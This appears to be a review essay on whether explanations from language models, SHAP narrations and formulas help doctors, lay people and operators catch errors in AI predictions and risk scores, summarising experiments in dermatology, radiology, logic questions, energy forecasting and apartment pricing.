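Overall gains did not differ significantly among the four groups, but when the classifier went from right to wrong, accuracy dropped significantly more with text than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035).

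Text has the highest overall figure only because the classifier was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, text raised the figure by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the classifier was wrong. If people reacted the same way to other classifiers, text would beat the bare prediction overall whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. But that calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and a missed melanoma is much worse than a needless visit to the doctor.

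The researchers produced the text in a way that made it likely to hide errors. They gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's label, and told it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person. They did not ask it whether the label was correct, and it had no information about how the classifier had reached that label. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign. Xu and colleagues say the texts rarely contained invented signs, but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

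A narrator that describes SHAP values has more information than GPT-4V had, because the values include factors that lowered the score. The danger of hiding an error is greater if an operator gives a chatbot a finished score and a record and asks why the score is high. Almost any record contains a few facts that would support a high score, and the chatbot will probably find them.

### Doctors looking at the same kind of text

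Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph alone, without a list of options. When they worked unaided, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with text raised it by 17.7. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so there is no sign that adding text made the physicians more accurate.

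Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because accuracy that starts at 11.5% can't fall far. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would score the same.

The physicians also resisted some good advice. The model was right about 80% of the time, but even with its help, the physicians' first choice was right in only about a third of cases. The correct diagnosis was among the three they could enter in about 60% of cases, so they seem to have often listed the model's answer below their own. Some of what looks like skill at rejecting the model's errors may therefore have been a general reluctance to put its answer first.

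Text seems to have improved the physicians' confidence calibration. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without any help. When the model was wrong, the formats without text worsened the physicians' calibration, but text did not. Among the public, text worsened calibration when the classifier was wrong.

Better calibration could be useful with a risk score even if accuracy stays the same, because a GP who knows she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. The physicians in the experiment could recommend seeing a dermatologist, a biopsy or both, but they were judging photographs rather than treating patients, so the experiment can't show whether patients would benefit.

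### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The most encouraging result for text among doctors comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

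| GPT-4's answer | Average length | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 209 words | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists with the step-by-step text did 7.2 points better than those with the standard answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The standard answer sometimes included a brief reason or a paraphrase of the case, which would tend to make the benefit of an explanation look smaller.

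A more serious complication is that GPT-4's own answers improved when the researchers told it to explain step by step, from 15 correct out of 20 patients to 16. Suppose radiologists are right 90% of the time when GPT-4 is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. One extra correct answer in 20 would raise their accuracy by 3 percentage points, even if nobody read the explanations.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the standard group (p = 0.016). In a second analysis, they included only patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format. The step-by-step group was right 94.0% of the time and the standard group 89.6%, and the explanations had no significant effect. The researchers object that this analysis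 leaves out the patients for whom help mattered most. But for those patients, the formats also differed in whether the diagnosis or explanation was correct, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the reasoning steps.

They think the step-by-step reasons helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures show that the steps exposed errors better than the list of five diagnoses did, but no better than the standard answer. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the steps, 30.6% with the standard answer and 80.0% with the list.

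The step-by-step group followed correct diagnoses slightly more often. They followed these diagnoses in 94.0% of cases when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was correct. The two figures cover different patients, some easier than others, but they are no evidence that radiologists accepted a diagnosis because its reasons were sound.

The result for the list is a warning for designers who want to show operators several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors can take a list of five as complete and stop looking for a sixth. GPT-4 also ranked the options and labelled one the best fit, so the list was still a recommendation. A tool that presented the evidence for each option without ranking the options might work differently.

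### Admission questions and visual puzzles

The clearest evidence that text can expose errors comes from logic questions, a task very unlike medicine. In one of its three experiments, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* split 80 people into four groups of 20 and had each person answer ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose questions so that it was right about six of the ten.

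| What people saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, people followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Deference alone can't explain this, because it would have led to fewer corrections. This was the only group to beat ChatGPT-5's own 60% accuracy, though people still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

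The groups were small, but a gain of 24 points is hard to attribute to chance. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting errors, so one of them is probably a mistake. It is unclear why the experts' explanations helped so much less. Part of the reason may be that readers rated them less clear than ChatGPT-5's (3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4).

The other two experiments used visual puzzles, in which people work out which picture completes a pattern. In the first, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing a model's answer, and after also seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heat map. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5. Adding the explanation raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

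In the second, 100 people were divided into five groups. The group without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and did not differ significantly from one another. People who saw text corrected 16.2% of the model's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability of each option. The differences in correction rates among the groups were just short of statistically significant (p = 0.055).

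### Reasons that contain no information

Some of the effect of text may have nothing to do with its content. In *The mindlessness of ostensibly thoughtful action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) describe an experiment in which people about to use a photocopier were asked to let someone else go first. When the person asking had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. Saying "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well (93%), although that is true of everyone at a photocopier. The term "placebic" for such empty reasons comes from this experiment.

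The less famous half of the experiment matters more for risk scores. When the request was for 20 pages, about 24% of people agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one. People seem to have considered the reason when the favour was a bigger inconvenience. By analogy, a placebic explanation might sway a fraud analyst who is clearing small payments, but have less effect on a screener who is deciding whether to investigate a family.

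*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with a real explanation, a placebic one or none. The placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. The experiment could easily have missed a difference with so few people, and it didn't measure whether anyone made better choices.

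Lukassen and colleagues built a placebo test for texts about SHAP values. Their model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations of the forecasts and then acted as readers. They had to judge how large a forecast's error would be, given the forecast, the factors, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's past accuracy.

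| Text shown | Correct judgements | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The figures fit this but don't establish it, because the rise with the wrong week's text just missed significance (p = 0.051), and not finding a difference between the two texts doesn't prove there was none. The rises were also tiny. In another of their experiments, readers had the same task and the same kinds of information, including the correct text, but got only 39.2% right instead of 47.9%, so differences of a few points in these experiments mean very little.

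Text did not significantly improve accuracy in two further tests, one on predicting how changes in certain factors would affect a forecast and one on learning from past examples.

### A faithful account of a faulty record

The most worrying energy experiment used unusual inputs. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's recent electricity use with false figures that were too low for the cold season or too high for the warm season. They recalculated the forecasts and the SHAP values, and had the language models write new explanations. The readers then judged whether each forecast was reliable.

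| | Called unreliable, without text | Called unreliable, with text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weeks | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Weeks with false figures | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Text halved the share of bad forecasts that readers caught. Readers were also slightly less likely to mistake a good forecast for a bad one, so the text seems to have made them less suspicious in general.

The explanations were faithful, since the false figures had produced those forecasts and SHAP values. If a clerk had recorded Joyce Acorn's age as 95 instead of 65, a faithful narrator would report that her advanced age had raised her risk. That sentence would describe the calculation correctly but make the mistake sound normal. This experiment is closer to risk scoring than the medical ones are, because a model computed a number from a table of factors and a language model put its SHAP values into words.

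Lukassen and colleagues suggest a separate warning when an input is outside its usual range, preferably placed before the explanation. An ordinary program can give this warning, but for electricity it would have to compare each figure with the usual range for the season, because 150 kilowatt-hours might be normal in January and strange in July.

### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

Lukassen and colleagues collected all 2,730 judgements from two language models, which had also written the explanations, so no person read any of them. The researchers describe the results as analogous to human behaviour and say that studies with people must come next. Their suggestion that fluent text might sway people even more is a guess.

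Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested how well such stand-ins work by running adapted versions of five earlier human experiments on 14 language models that can also process images. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations by usefulness in the same order as people had, not whether they reproduced people's actual scores.

A language model may overrate every explanation and still rank them correctly. It will put two explanations in the right order if its errors on them differ by less than people's results do. The ranking becomes unreliable when people's results for two explanations are close together, because a small difference between the model's errors can then reverse the order.

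One of the five experiments was about healthcare staff who used three kinds of explanation to improve a model. For 12 of the 14 language models, the order of the three kinds correlated positively with the order found among people. However, a random order of three items would correlate positively half the time, and the confidence interval was entirely above zero for only five models. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to complement tests with people, not to replace them.

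By this standard, the two-point gap between real and placebic texts is far too small to trust. The halving of caught errors is more credible, because it is larger and compares two very different conditions, text and no text. But sampling a language model many times doesn't reproduce the differences between people, so it can't show whether an engineer who knows the household would have noticed the false figures.

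### People who saw the whole formula

Experiments with people partly support the worry about unusual inputs, even when the explanation is not text. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's price, while others also saw the complete formula, a linear regression with its coefficients. The formula used either two or eight factors, but the predicted prices were the same in every group, so only the presentation differed.

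The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these prices. The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation, and people shown one with only two factors were the best at predicting the model's prices, but understanding the model did not make them better at noticing its mistakes.

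The researchers suspected that people were too busy with the coefficients to look properly at the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed some people a note saying that the apartment was unusual. With the note, the difference between people who saw the formula and those who didn't almost disappeared.

This finding should carry over to risk scores fairly well. Participants read a table of factors and a number from a model, much as an operator does, although they were not professionals and nobody's health was at stake. The finding suggests that one sentence about what is odd in the record could help people notice an error more than a full account of the calculation would.

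### Whether the reader can check the text

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify, which fits some of these results. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so if the explanation is that a rule excludes option B, the reader can check this against the rule.

But text did not help with the visual puzzles, which also contained everything needed to solve them. Perhaps matching a written description to a grid of shapes is nearly as hard as solving the puzzle. Having the evidence on the screen isn't enough if checking an explanation takes as much work as finding the answer.

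Checking the text has a different limit in the mole example. A reader could confirm from the photographs that the two halves of the mole didn't match, as described in the text, but the diagnosis was still wrong. Valid steps from the given facts settle the answer to a logic question, but a diagnosis can be wrong even when every statement in its explanation is true, because someone has picked the facts that support it.

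Risk scores have the same limit as diagnoses, so checking can only expose errors in the record. To help readers find those errors, a text should state the recorded values, including the ones that didn't raise the score. A GP who has just seen Joyce's loose clothes can correct "The record shows no weight loss", but "Her symptoms are concerning" contains no recorded value to correct.

### Whether expertise protects the reader

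Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's view that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and test the explanation against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the experiment gave the two groups different tasks, and the physicians' accuracy was so low that it could not have fallen much further.

A fairer test of expertise gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they were never right when the model was wrong. Expertise seems to help a little, since the share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians after adjustment for other differences (p = 0.037).

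Deferential members of the public were also less accurate before they saw the prediction (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest). Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Part of this difference follows from how deference was defined, because somebody who is bad at recognising melanoma is more likely to be wrong on both of the cases the classifier got wrong, even if they ignore its prediction.

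In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explained predictions than with predictions alone, and the improvement did not correlate with their experience. In the published version, their average accuracy was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% without, but individual results varied: 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations combining text with marked regions of the image raised dermatologists' confidence and trust.

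Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found a similar spread among ten clinicians estimating foetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's prediction, and to 14.3 with explanations made of images and heat maps. The second fall was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, but the clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved.

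That last result is fragile because it comes from only ten people. If it holds up, a hospital would learn more from letting its staff try an explanation on past cases than from sorting staff by seniority. The kind of expertise probably matters more than the amount, since a GP may know a great deal about cancer but nothing about how QCancer treats a missing entry.

### Whether the reader decides first

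Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the prediction. Half answered before seeing it and could then revise. The other half saw it with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the prediction hidden. By the second answer, the two halves were equally accurate, among both the public and the physicians.

The researchers still recommend that people commit to an answer before seeing the prediction, because seeing it first seemed to make more of them deferential. Among the public, the deferential share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the groups with text. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so that rise amounts to roughly four people.

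Better evidence comes from experiments on numerical estimates. Green and Chen randomly assigned people to estimate a risk before seeing the score, and found a small gain in accuracy even without an explanation of the score. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, people also gave their own price first. Those who saw the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than similar people had in the first two experiments. This comparison between separate experiments was not randomised, but the researchers plausibly suggest that people who had just priced an apartment had already looked at its bathrooms.

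Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. The two sets of findings are compatible if early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and the doctor would not have thought of the answer, but does harm when the advice is wrong and the doctor would otherwise have noticed the error.

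Whether operators should record their own view before seeing a risk score therefore depends on what they can add. A screener who has just heard a caller describe a child's injuries knows something the model doesn't, so she has good reason to write down her view first. A fraud analyst who sees only the data the model used has less reason to do so, and couldn't spare the time to do it for hundreds of payments a day.

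An easier option is to reorder the page. It could show any unusual entries and the facts the model leaves out first, then the score, then the reasons, so that the operator would look at the record before she had a number to justify. None of these experiments tested that order with people reading risk scores.
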